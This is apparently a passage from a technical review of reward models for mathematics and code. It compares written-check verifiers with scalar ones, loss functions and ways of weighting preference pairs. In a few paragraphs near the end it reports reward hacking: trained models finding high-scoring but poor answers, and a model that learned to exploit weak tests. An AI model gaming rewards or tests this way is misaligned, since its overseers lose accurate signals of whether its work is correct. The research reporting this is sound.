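where $v_i$ is the $i$-th written check. The model needs examples of such checks to learn from. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote them with a correct solution in view, and the researchers kept those whose verdict matched the known label.

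One GSM8K problem asks how much Tim saves by replacing a $60 cable package with streaming. Netflix costs $10, and two other services normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for the pair. The wrong solution prices the pair at $8 instead of $16. A verifier that outputs a single number gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. The generative verifier recalculated the price of the pair, found the error and scored the solution 0.0015. Its result was less clear for an algebra slip in a harder problem. Its 32 checks averaged 0.438, which means that many of them leaned towards accepting the wrong solution.

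The single-number verifier learned from solutions labelled right or wrong, using binary cross-entropy loss instead of the Bradley-Terry loss, so preference labels can't explain its mistakes. The comparison is also fairly well matched, since both verifiers used the same Gemma base models.

Much of the improvement that the paper's abstract reports comes from having any verifier at all. These are the accuracies of best-of-32 selection on four mathematics subjects from the MMLU exam questions, in per cent, with verifiers trained only on grade-school problems:

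| Subject | One answer, no verifier | Single-number verifier | Written checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

Writing adds between 0.5 and 3.5 points, with larger gains on harder subjects. The advantage was bigger on MATH, where the generative verifier needed 6.4 times fewer candidate solutions to match the single-number verifier's best-of-32 result.

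The version that answers "Yes" or "No" without a written check did about as well as the single-number verifier, or slightly better. So the benefit came from the written reasoning, not from replacing a number with a word. But the reasoning also added supervision, because Gemini's checks located each error, while the single-number verifier's training labels indicated only that an error existed. Zhang and colleagues did not test code.

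### Judges for every kind of prompt

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended written judgement beyond problems with a right answer. Its model, from DeepSeek, reads a prompt and one or more answers, writes criteria suited to the prompt, criticises each answer against them and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Training begins with sampled judgements that agree with the labels. Reinforcement learning then gives the model a reward of +1 if the answer labelled best gets strictly the highest score and −1 if it doesn't. The method therefore works with any preference dataset, even one without written critiques.

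Writing doesn't automatically improve judgements of correctness. In one of their comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion parameters scored 66.7% on the correctness part of PPE, while a model of the same size that writes a critique before scoring got 62.4% and a prompted judge got 58.8%. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces figures in which DeepSeek's generative model beat the Bradley-Terry model on two broader tests, whose totals don't separate out mathematics or code. It scored 86.0% against 81.7% on RewardBench, and 69.0% against 57.9% on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

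RM-R1 is a family of judges that read two answers together and name the better one. Each model first classifies the prompt as chat or reasoning. It writes a list of criteria if the prompt is chat, or solves the problem and compares both answers with its own solution if the prompt is reasoning.

Chen and colleagues trained the main version in two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate written judgements of just under 9,000 pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote these judgements, and OpenAI's o3, shown the right verdicts, corrected the ones that were wrong, about a quarter of the total. In the second stage, the model went through reinforcement learning on 64,000 pairs, with a reward that depended only on its final choice. Another version skips the first stage and starts from a model that had already learned to reason from 800,000 DeepSeek examples.

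The larger of these DeepSeek-based judges, with 32 billion parameters, scored 91.8% on RM-Bench's mathematics and 74.1% on its code. Chen and colleagues put the previous best scores at 73% and 63%. Their judges differ from the scalar models in the comparison in both base model and training data. The researchers left out the Magpie Ultra part of the Skywork data because its rejected answers contained stray markers, and added 8,000 pairs of working and buggy code and 10,000 pairs on mathematics.

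They did run a closer comparison, in which the same base model learned to give only the verdict. These are overall RM-Bench accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Written reasoning | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---:|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best scalar model they list | No | 70.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained on verdicts | No | 75.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, RM-R1 training | Yes | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B, RM-R1 training | Yes | 83.9 |

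The Qwen version of RM-R1 leads the best scalar model by 8.2 points, but the verdict-only model also leads it by 4.5. That leaves 3.7 points for training with written reasoning, including whatever the model learned from Claude and o3. When both versions trained on only the 9,000 pairs with written judgements, the difference was 1.5 points.

The verdict-only model sees both answers at once and can look for where they differ, so it isn't a scalar model either. For this reason, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a language model for Indian languages, warns that a pairwise judge's RM-Bench scores are not directly comparable with those of scalar models.

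The best scalar model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scores 96% on this benchmark, well above RM-R1, so one pass can be enough for this benchmark with suitable training data.

### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs of answers, each with one objectively correct and one incorrect. As in RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both answers, and the researchers kept only questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The pairs cover knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42). The coding problems come from programming contests.

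Judges that compare two answers often favour whichever comes first. Tan and colleagues therefore run each judge twice, with the order swapped, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guesses afresh each time would get only about 25%. Scalar models score each answer separately, so order can't affect them and guessing gives 50%. The benchmark is thus stricter with written judges, which matters when they lose to scalar models and makes their wins more impressive. Accuracies in per cent:

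| Judge | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scalar | 76.8 | 50.0 | 62.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scalar | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o, writes its own answer first | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes its own answer first | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning model | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
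| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, medium | 85.7 | 92.9 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini, high | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

Four of the five scalar models that Tan and colleagues tested ranked exactly half of the coding pairs correctly, and the fifth got 54.8%. With 42 pairs, the standard error for guessing is 7.7 points, so none did detectably better than chance. The larger Skywork model nevertheless matched o3-mini on its low setting in mathematics. One would expect this pattern if a single pass can follow written working but can't run a program.

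The three o3-mini rows are the most direct evidence that extra computation helps, because they test one model at three levels of effort. Its coding score rose from 35 of 42 pairs to all 42. GPT-4o gained 5.7 points overall from writing its own answer first but lost one pair on coding, so a short piece of writing isn't necessarily a useful check. GPT-4o is also at a disadvantage because it wrote all the wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8% on a second set of pairs, which it had written itself.

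The models also misjudged solutions to some coding problems they could solve themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% correctly, and GPT-4o solved 73.8% but judged only 59.5% correctly. In mathematics, both did better as judges than as solvers. Tan and colleagues conclude that code is harder to evaluate and that logical errors in mathematics are easier to spot.

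Newer judges score much higher. *JudgeProfile* (September 2026) lists starting scores of 93.5% for Kimi-K3, 90.9% for Qwen 3.6-27B, 88.3% for Gemma-4-31B and 71.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But these scores may not cover mathematics or code. Each corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 154, the size of the knowledge category, and 93.5% isn't possible with 350 pairs. For scalar models, Wang and colleagues list 63.8% for Starling-RM-34B and 58.4% for Eurus-RM-7b in their paper on diffusion reward models, but both models date from 2024 or earlier.

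The quality of a written check matters as well as its length. *Judging the Justification* (2026) compares judgements that all reach the correct verdict and trains the judge to prefer the better-justified ones. Adding these comparisons to ordinary training on verdicts raised by up to 6.2 points the share of pairs that a judge got right in both orders.

### Scoring a solution without its question

If a one-pass model checks solutions, its scores should depend on the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* by removing or altering parts of the input. Their reward models learned from correctness labels on mathematics, not from Bradley-Terry pairs, so style preferences in human labels can't explain the results.

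Removing the question changed the scores less than removing half of the solution's steps. It also made little difference when a reward model chose the best of 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen model averaged 64.4% on four mathematics tests by itself, and selection raised the average to 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. On the 500 MATH problems, selection was slightly more accurate without the question (86.0%) than with it (85.4%).

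Solutions usually repeat the important numbers from the question, and a reader can find an arithmetic slip without seeing the question itself. But some errors can't be found without it. For example, Tim's streaming bill looks correct unless the reader knows that the two services cost $10 each.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the question with random ones and, in a separate test, paired solutions with the wrong questions. Changing the numbers moved the scores most, especially on GSM8K. The researchers take this as a sign that the models look for consistency instead of understanding the problem, but a competent checker's scores would change too, because a correct solution is normally wrong for a question with different numbers. Mismatching the questions moved the scores less, which is harder to reconcile with competent checking. A solution to one problem almost never solves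 another, so the scores should have moved at least as much as they did for changed numbers.

The models therefore seem to match numbers and check whether the working is consistent, without reliably checking whether it answers the question. The experiment can't show that the single pass is the cause. That would require running the same test on generative verifiers. Training on deliberately mismatched questions might also teach a one-pass model to detect them.

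### Where written judges lose

The strongest evidence against this view comes from code. On the functional correctness part of Themis-CodeRewardBench, Paul and colleagues had reward models score programs one at a time, without tests or a reference solution. Accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Type | Functional correctness |
|---|---|---:|
| CodeScaler-8B | Scalar | 87.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 87.3 |
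| Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle | Generative | 79.3 |
| R3-Qwen3-14B | Generative | 56.8 |
| R3-Qwen3-8B | Generative | 52.9 |

The best of these generative models has four times as many parameters as the two scalar models and still trails by 8 points. R3-Qwen3-8B and the Skywork model both start from Qwen3 at the same size, yet they score 34 points apart. Their training data differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the reasoning, but it does show that written reasoning isn't sufficient by itself.

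Paul and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the "low resolution of text-based scoring." A scalar model can give two programs 7.6 and 7.9, but a judge restricted to whole numbers gives both an 8. The tie normally counts as a failure.

Ties can make an informative judge score below chance. Suppose a judge gives correct programs a 7, 8 or 9 in 20%, 50% and 30% of cases, and gives wrong programs the same scores in 30%, 50% and 20%. For a random pair, the correct program wins 39% of the time, loses 24% and ties 37%. The judge's accuracy is 39% if ties count as failures and 57.5% if they are split evenly. R3-Qwen3-4B scored 21.8% on the benchmark's memory-efficiency pairs, and frequent ties are a more plausible explanation than a strong preference for wasteful code.

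Generative judges can give fine-grained scores. Zhang and colleagues use the probability of "Yes" as the score, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Liu, Wang and colleagues add up the whole-number scores from several sampled judgements. With 32 samples, the total can range from 32 to 320, so two programs that would both get an 8 from a single judgement might get totals of 251 and 258. This method requires 32 written judgements per answer.

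A judge can also avoid ties by naming a winner directly, as RM-R1 does. This is awkward for best-of-N because comparing every pair of 16 candidates takes 120 judgements, and the verdicts may not form a consistent order.

Another solution is to let the model write its reasoning but have a scalar layer produce the score. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) trains a text generator and a scalar model together, so the generator learns to write reasoning that helps the scalar model predict the preferred answer. The combination reached 82.8% on RM-Bench and 72.1% on the correctness part of PPE, and outperformed a generative counterpart. This is consistent with the idea that writing out the reasoning improves accuracy and producing the score as text reduces it. It also means that a scalar reward model can use more than one forward pass, although most use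 only one.

### When written reasoning pays

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) ran a more controlled test on code in *Aletheia*, using verifiers of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each verifier saw two to five programs written by the same model and had to pick the only one that passed every test. They trained versions with and without long reasoning for the same number of updates. Reasoning helped the small verifiers little but was essential at 14 billion parameters. It mattered most when the wrong programs were nearly right, passing 70 to 90% of the tests.

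Two of the three *Aletheia* researchers also worked on the Themis study, and the two results are compatible. In *Aletheia*, the verifier compares programs side by side and picks one, so it never has to give a numerical score. The verifiers without long reasoning were also generative, so the experiment measures the value of reasoning but not the difference between generative and scalar models.

Written reasoning is also wasted on easy cases. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model give several short answers in parallel. If at least 80% of them agree, the model stops there. Otherwise it writes out several chains of reasoning, and a small trained scorer picks the best one instead of a vote. About 58% of the benchmark samples needed no long reasoning.

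On RM-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 66.8% on mathematics and 54.4% on code, compared with 60.6% and 54.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar model of 2024. At 32 billion parameters, the scores rose to 80.0% and 66.5%. As in *Aletheia*, being able to reason did not help a small model on code, while larger models did better.

The stopping rule is based on the idea that agreement signals an easy question, but quick answers can also agree because they share a mistake. If a wrong program looks convincing enough to make every quick answer wrong, the model accepts it without writing a check, even though a check would be most useful in such a case.

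## The view that comparisons are the wrong supervision for right and wrong

A written check of a solution ends in a verdict on that solution alone, but the Bradley-Terry loss uses only which of two answers was preferred. For a pair of programs, the label looks the same whether both work, both fail or only one works.

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, argue that comparisons suit conversation better than reasoning. An open-ended request has many valid answers, so "better" is a natural label. A mathematics problem has few correct answers and far more incorrect ones. In their view, training should therefore raise the scores of correct answers as well as widen their lead over incorrect ones.

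### Four answers and no threshold

Take two problems, each with one right and one wrong answer, and suppose that the training pairs only compare answers to the same problem. Two possible sets of scores:

| Answer | First set | Second set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Problem 1, right | 5 | 1 |
| Problem 1, wrong | 3 | −1 |
| Problem 2, right | −1 | 1 |
| Problem 2, wrong | −3 | −1 |

The right answer outscores the wrong one by 2 in every pair, so both sets have the same loss, 0.127 per pair. A threshold of 0 separates right answers from wrong ones in the second set, but no threshold can in the first, because the wrong answer to problem 1 outscores the right answer to problem 2. A real network computes all four scores with the same weights, so its scores for the two problems may not drift this far apart, but the loss does nothing to prevent it.

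A developer needs a threshold to decide whether to show an answer, sample again or report failure, but not to run best-of-N or measure pairwise accuracy. RM-Bench compares answers to the same prompt, so the missing threshold can't explain why reward models ranked GPT-4o's wrong programs above its right ones. To explain those errors, supporters of this view must also argue that learning one standard of correctness for all problems makes a model better at recognising correctness in each.

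Comparisons can also put scores on a common level if they pair answers from different prompts. Suppose the example included one more pair, the right answer to problem 2 against the wrong answer to problem 1. The loss on that pair is 4.018 under the first set of scores and 0.127 under the second. If every right answer outscores every wrong one across all problems, a single threshold separates them. The level of each prompt's scores is therefore free because answers are paired within a prompt, and a developer could remove that freedom while keeping the Bradley-Terry loss.

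Sun and colleagues tried cross-prompt pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a stronger reward model as the annotator. The resulting reward models selected better answers than those trained on same-prompt pairs, especially when the two answers to a prompt were similar in quality. A person might struggle to say whether a good poem is better than a mediocre recipe, but could easily rank a correct proof above a broken program.

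### When one answer always wins

The Bradley-Terry formula suits contests with uncertain outcomes. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive it by assuming that each annotator sees an answer's true value plus a personal bias, and that the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. A good set of tests has no such bias, so the working program beats the broken one every time, and the probability the reward model has to match is 1.

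When every label favors the same answer, as with 100 unanimous raters, no finite score gap is large enough to fit the labels. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that sparse data can cause the same problem even when people disagree. If 80% of raters would prefer answer A, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and a single rater's label always looks unanimous.

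Several things keep the gap finite in practice. The correction soon becomes tiny, and training stops after a limited number of passes. Developers also use regularisation, which restrains extreme scores. Pairs with similar features but opposite labels narrow the gap, though labels from tests should contain fewer such contradictions. Azar and colleagues observe that reward models end up underfitted, which they consider useful because it keeps later reinforcement learning closer to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, and in their analysis its ideal solution gives the losing answer zero probability, however strong the penalty for leaving the reference model.

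Near-certain outcomes also make the reward gap hard to estimate. In Sun and colleagues' analysis, converting an error in the predicted probability $p$ into an error in the gap multiplies it by $1/(p(1-p))$. An error of half a percentage point shifts the gap by 0.02 at even odds but by about 0.5 near 99%. For this reason, they recommend comparing answers of fairly similar quality.

The usual loss for classifying a single correct answer, $-\log \sigma(r)$, also keeps falling as the score $r$ grows. The infinite optimum therefore comes from combining a logistic probability with a label treated as certain, not from using comparisons. Azar and colleagues' alternative to DPO still learns from pairs but uses a squared error with a finite target.

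### Supervising single answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K, trained verifiers to judge whether a solution is correct and then kept the highest-ranked candidate. *V-STaR* (2024) describes the procedure. A language model writes several solutions to each training problem, and the developer labels each one $z = 1$ if it is correct and $z = 0$ if it isn't. The verifier learns by predicting both the text of the solutions and their labels. The standard classification loss for such a label is

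$$L_{\text{class}} = -z \log \sigma(r) - (1 - z)\log(1 - \sigma(r)).$$

A score of 0 now corresponds to a 50% chance of being correct. On the four answers above, the average classification loss is 1.104 for the first set of scores and 0.313 for the second, so training would favour the set with a usable threshold.

Yuan and colleagues combined both kinds of supervision in the objective for their Eurus reward model. With $r_c$ and $r_r$ as the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, it is

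$$L_{\text{Eurus}} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r) - \log \sigma(r_c) - \log \sigma(-r_r).$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The others push the correct answer's score up and the incorrect answer's score down, whatever the gap between them. In the first set of scores, the Bradley-Terry term pushes down the score of the wrong answer to problem 1 with a force of only 0.119, because the pair is already in the right order. The absolute term adds a force of 0.953, because a score of 3 is far too high for a wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues applied all three terms only to their reasoning data, where known solutions determined the labels. They used the Bradley-Terry term alone for general preference data.

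Sun and colleagues drop the comparison. They treat the chosen and rejected answers as separate examples of a winner and a loser, and train an ordinary classifier:

$$L_{\text{Sun}} = -\log \sigma(r_c) - \log \sigma(-r_r).$$

The two absolute terms of the Eurus objective train the reward model to classify each answer as a winner or a loser. If it classifies both answers in a pair correctly, it also ranks them correctly, so the share of misranked pairs can't exceed the sum of the error rates on winners and losers. But the labels still come from comparisons, so a correct program that lost to a faster correct program is labeled a loser, and the score estimates an answer's chance of winning rather than its chance of being correct. Only training on correctness labels, as Cobbe and colleagues did, resolves the original objection to comparisons.

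A further option is to keep the two kinds of supervision in separate output layers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one layer on comparisons and another to predict ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity. With $f$ for the shared network's vector, $w_S$ and $W_M$ for the weights of the two layers, and $a$ for the ratings, the loss is

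$$L = -\log \sigma\left(w_S^\top (f_c - f_r)\right) + \left\|W_M^\top f - a\right\|^2.$$

The comparison layer's scores still have no fixed zero, so the ratings can help it only by changing the vectors it takes as input. On general preference data, adding the ratings made the comparison score a better guide for best-of-N and reinforcement learning on unfamiliar prompts. This gives some support to the claim that absolute labels improve a model's representations, although the experiments did not cover mathematics or code.

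### Results on reasoning data

Yuan and colleagues' most direct test was to train their 7-billion-parameter reward model with parts of the objective removed. RewardBench accuracies, in per cent:

| Training terms | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Comparison and absolute | 96.5 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 87.0 |
| Comparison only | 96.4 | 59.9 | 79.5 | 77.5 |
| Absolute only | 96.8 | 58.5 | 83.8 | 84.2 |

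Removing the absolute terms lowered the Reasoning score by 9.5 points, while removing the comparison lowered it by 2.8. On AutoJ, which measures agreement with human judgements, the absolute-only version matched the full version on code at 67.5% and beat it on mathematics, 66.7% to 62.5%.

Half of the Reasoning score comes from RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where authorship reveals which answer is correct. If accuracy on code didn't change, the gain on those pairs was 19 points, and a shift in stylistic preference could produce much of that. Authorship may have been a cue in training as well. When a weaker model failed on a hard problem, Yuan and colleagues tried stronger ones, up to GPT-4 Turbo, to get a correct answer, so correct answers came disproportionately from stronger models.

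The full model, Eurus-RM-7b, did only modestly better than guessing on RM-Bench's code pairs. There is no RM-Bench score for the comparison-only version, so how much the absolute terms affected that result is unknown. The models that Xu and colleagues tested had also learned from correctness labels, as had the verifier that accepted the mispriced streaming bill. Training a model on single answers labelled right or wrong evidently doesn't ensure that it checks the answers it judges.

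Yuan and colleagues based their argument partly on models that write answers. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.5% across 12 tests before preference training and 44.5% after DPO. It averaged 48.8% after KTO and 48.1% after NCA, two methods that kept the chosen answers' implicit rewards rising. On LeetCode programming problems, DPO cut the model's score from 20.0% to 8.3%. The final rewards of chosen answers followed the same order as overall performance, but three methods provide only weak evidence of a correlation. The finding also applies poorly to scalar reward models, which can rank answers correctly even if the chosen answer's score falls.

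Sun and colleagues' much larger study, with over 12,000 runs, used the helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their classifier usually selected better answers than the Bradley-Terry model and was less affected by wrong labels, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Labels from thorough tests should be at least that accurate, so on this evidence the comparison loss may do best in the conditions where critics consider it unsuitable, though reasoning data could behave differently.

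### Rewards from rules and tests

A developer who can check solutions automatically may not need a reward model at all. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained their first reasoning model with two equally weighted, rule-based rewards. One was for accuracy, which a program checked by comparing the final answer to a math problem with the known answer or by running code on test cases. The other was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

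They deliberately avoided neural reward models for these tasks. In their experience, large-scale reinforcement learning leads to reward hacking, where the trained model finds answers that score well without being good. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes compute and complicates the process. This objection applies to every learned scorer, including one trained on correctness labels, so it isn't specific to the Bradley-Terry loss. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that the problem grows during training because, as the model being trained changes, its answers move further from anything the reward model has seen.

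For other tasks, Guo and colleagues did use learned rewards. They trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs, none of them on reasoning questions, and a safety model on single answers labelled safe or unsafe. They limited these preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because longer use risked reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. This shows that optimising a biased preference score can hurt performance, but it gives little evidence of how well a reward model trained on code would judge code.

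The reinforcement learning method they used, GRPO, also discards the absolute level of the scores. It samples a group of answers to one question and converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces that answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If a reward model scores four wrong answers −3.0, −3.1, −3.2 and −3.3, the best of them gets an advantage of 1.34. One right answer among four gets 1.73 when the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training thus reinforces a slightly less bad answer almost as strongly as a correct one. A correctness classifier would cause the same problem if its scores for the four answers differed even slightly. The 1-or-0 reward avoids this by giving all four exactly 0, so the group has no effect on training.

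That same property makes execution rewards sparse. If 2% of sampled programs pass the tests, a group of 16 contains no success 72% of the time. In a study from May 2026, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, looked for denser alternatives. They trained four code models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on hard problems with one reward at a time: correct format, valid syntax, similarity to a reference, static checking or execution. Static checking analyses code without running it, so it can find an undefined variable but usually not a wrong result. These are the averages of the five benchmark scores that they published for each model, in per cent:

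| Model | Before training | Execution | Static checking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.0 |
| Seed-Coder | 70.7 | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| DiffuCoder | 53.9 | 52.2 | 55.5 |
| Dream-Coder | 58.8 | 59.4 | 61.4 |

Execution was clearly better for Qwen2.5-Coder. Ouyang and colleagues call static checking the better choice for the other three models, though the two methods are nearly tied for Seed-Coder. Static checking helped both DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, which are diffusion models that revise a whole program repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. It also cut training time by up to half for Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder. Many of the differences are small, and one HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points.

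A check that can't establish correctness may therefore be more useful for training than the most accurate label available, if it distinguishes between programs that all fail their tests. None of the five rewards was a learned reward model, so the study doesn't show how a Bradley-Terry score would have compared.

### The case for keeping comparisons

Much real code has no adequate tests, and even the original tests for standard exercises miss errors. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 88.4% of HumanEval but 84.1% of HumanEval+, which has the same problems and more tests, so about seven of the 145 programs that passed the original tests were wrong. Evaluation can also be slow for larger software projects, which is why Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering.

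Rule-based rewards can also be unreliable when the rule is weak. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a model trained with reinforcement learning learned to exploit weak tests.

A comparison can still be true when incomplete tests make a correctness label false. If one program passes the available tests but fails on a rare input, and another fails the basic cases, the first is wrongly labeled correct but is still better than the second. Comparisons can also rank two working programs by speed or readability, and two broken ones by how much of the task they complete, whereas a right-or-wrong label gives both programs in each pair the same rating.

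The cancellation that critics object to gives same-prompt pairs another advantage. Suppose half the training problems are easy, with 90% of sampled solutions correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A classifier that recognises only a problem's difficulty can label 90% of the solutions correctly and reduce its average loss from 0.693 to 0.325. Yet it gives every solution to the same problem the same score, so it is useless for best-of-N. Under the Bradley-Terry loss with same-prompt pairs, difficulty cancels out of the score gap, so recognising it can't lower the loss. Cross-prompt pairs don't prevent this shortcut, because a correct answer drawn at random is more likely to come from an easy problem.

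A developer can get the same protection for a classifier by using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem. The Eurus reasoning data already does this, since each pair contains one right and one wrong solution. If the model gives both solutions the same score $b$, the two absolute terms add up to $-\log \sigma(b) - \log \sigma(-b)$, which is lowest at $b = 0$ for every problem, easy or hard. The terms therefore set a common threshold without rewarding the model for recognising difficulty.

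## Whether pairs with weak preferences should be boosted, kept or dropped

A developer who trains on comparisons must decide how much each pair should count, which is difficult when a rater called the answers only slightly different or a reward model scores them almost equally. The developer should drop the pair if its label is noise, but give it more weight if one answer contains a decisive error that the rater or the model missed.

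Researchers have both boosted and dropped such pairs. Xie and colleagues boost pairs whose final-layer vectors lie close together. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes removing samples with similar responses before training the reward model. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, report that Meta also merged the top two of its four preference ratings and discarded pairs with the lower two.

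The strength of a preference can differ from the gap between the reward model's scores. A one-letter bug that makes a program useless justifies a strong preference for the correct version, but a reward model that doesn't detect the bug gives both versions nearly the same score. A rule that drops weak pairs might therefore keep this pair if it uses ratings but drop it if it uses scores.

### One pair under different losses

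One of the two Go versions of `LargestPrimeFactor` is wrong and returns 1 for every valid input. Suppose a rater reads both without running them, finds them almost alike, and calls the correct one "slightly better". The reward model scores the wrong one 0.5 higher, so the score gap $d$ is −0.5. Suppose also that a chat pair is rated "much better" and the model already scores the preferred response 2 higher, so $d$ is 2.

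*Llama 2* uses the margin loss $-\log\sigma(d - m)$, which puts preference strength, $m$, inside the logarithm. This keeps the correction large for strongly rated pairs even when the model already ranks them correctly. Meta tried two scales for the four ratings, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 3 to 0.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, put the strength outside the logarithm:

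$$L = -m \log \sigma(d).$$

The correction is $m(1 - \sigma(d))$, which has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once.

The remaining options change the label. Let $z$ be the probability that the chosen answer deserves to win. The loss and its gradient are

$$L = -z\log\sigma(d) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-d), \qquad \frac{dL}{dd} = \sigma(d) - z.$$

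Ordinary training sets $z = 1$. Label smoothing sets it slightly lower, for example at 0.9, for every pair regardless of rating. Graded labels let $z$ depend on the rating, with $z = 0.5$ for a tie. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer, which gives $z = 0.75$.

The table gives the size of the correction to the score gap for both pairs, with $m = 1$ for "slightly better" and $m = 3$ for "much better". In the graded and tie rows, the chat pair keeps a label of 1.

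| Treatment | Code pair, gap −0.5 | Chat pair, gap 2 | Gap at which the code pair's correction reaches zero |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain Bradley-Terry loss | 0.62 | 0.12 | none |
| Strength inside the loss | 0.82 | 0.73 | none |
| Strength as a multiplier | 0.62 | 0.36 | none |
| Label smoothing, $z = 0.9$ | 0.52 | 0.02 | 2.20 |
| Graded label, $z = 0.75$ | 0.37 | 0.12 | 1.10 |
| Tie, $z = 0.5$ | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
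| Dropped | 0 | 0.12 | – |

The ratio between the two corrections matters more than their size, because a developer can rescale both by changing the learning rate. Under the plain loss, the misranked code pair gets about five times the correction of the chat pair. The multiplier cuts that to 1.7 times, and the margin cuts it to 1.1. Both methods shift training effort from a weakly rated pair that the model misranks to a strongly rated pair that it already ranks correctly.

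Label smoothing does the reverse, giving the code pair 27 times the correction of the chat pair. Xie and colleagues describe smoothing as a uniform reduction of the gradient that further weakens updates from close pairs. The reduction is the same absolute amount for every pair, but it removes a sixth of the code pair's correction and five sixths of the chat pair's. Once a pair's gap passes 2.20, the correction reverses and narrows the gap.

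A graded label of 0.75 is wrong for the code pair, because a test would rank the correct program higher every time. The label does little harm to the ranking, though, since a model that reaches the target gap of 1.10 puts the correct program first. A tie label is worse because it moves the gap from −0.5 up to 0 and then holds it there.

### Ties and learned thresholds

Statisticians have a version of the Bradley-Terry model that gives ties their own probability. It adds a parameter $\lambda \ge 1$, and the probability that the chosen answer wins outright becomes

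$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(d - \log\lambda).$$

This has the same form as the margin loss, with one margin for all pairs. With $\lambda = 2$ and equal scores, a win, a loss and a tie each have a probability of one third. Liu, Pan and colleagues reject this model for reward modelling because it adds a parameter to tune and allows only three outcomes. Ranking answers also doesn't require predicting ties.

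*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to any number of ratings. Its model learns thresholds on the score gap, and each rating corresponds to the interval between two of them. If the thresholds around "slightly better" are 0.5 and 1.5, the loss for that rating is lowest at a gap of 1, so training reduces larger gaps. The code pair would get a correction of 0.61. On new data, the trained models predicted the rating to within one level about 85% of the time.

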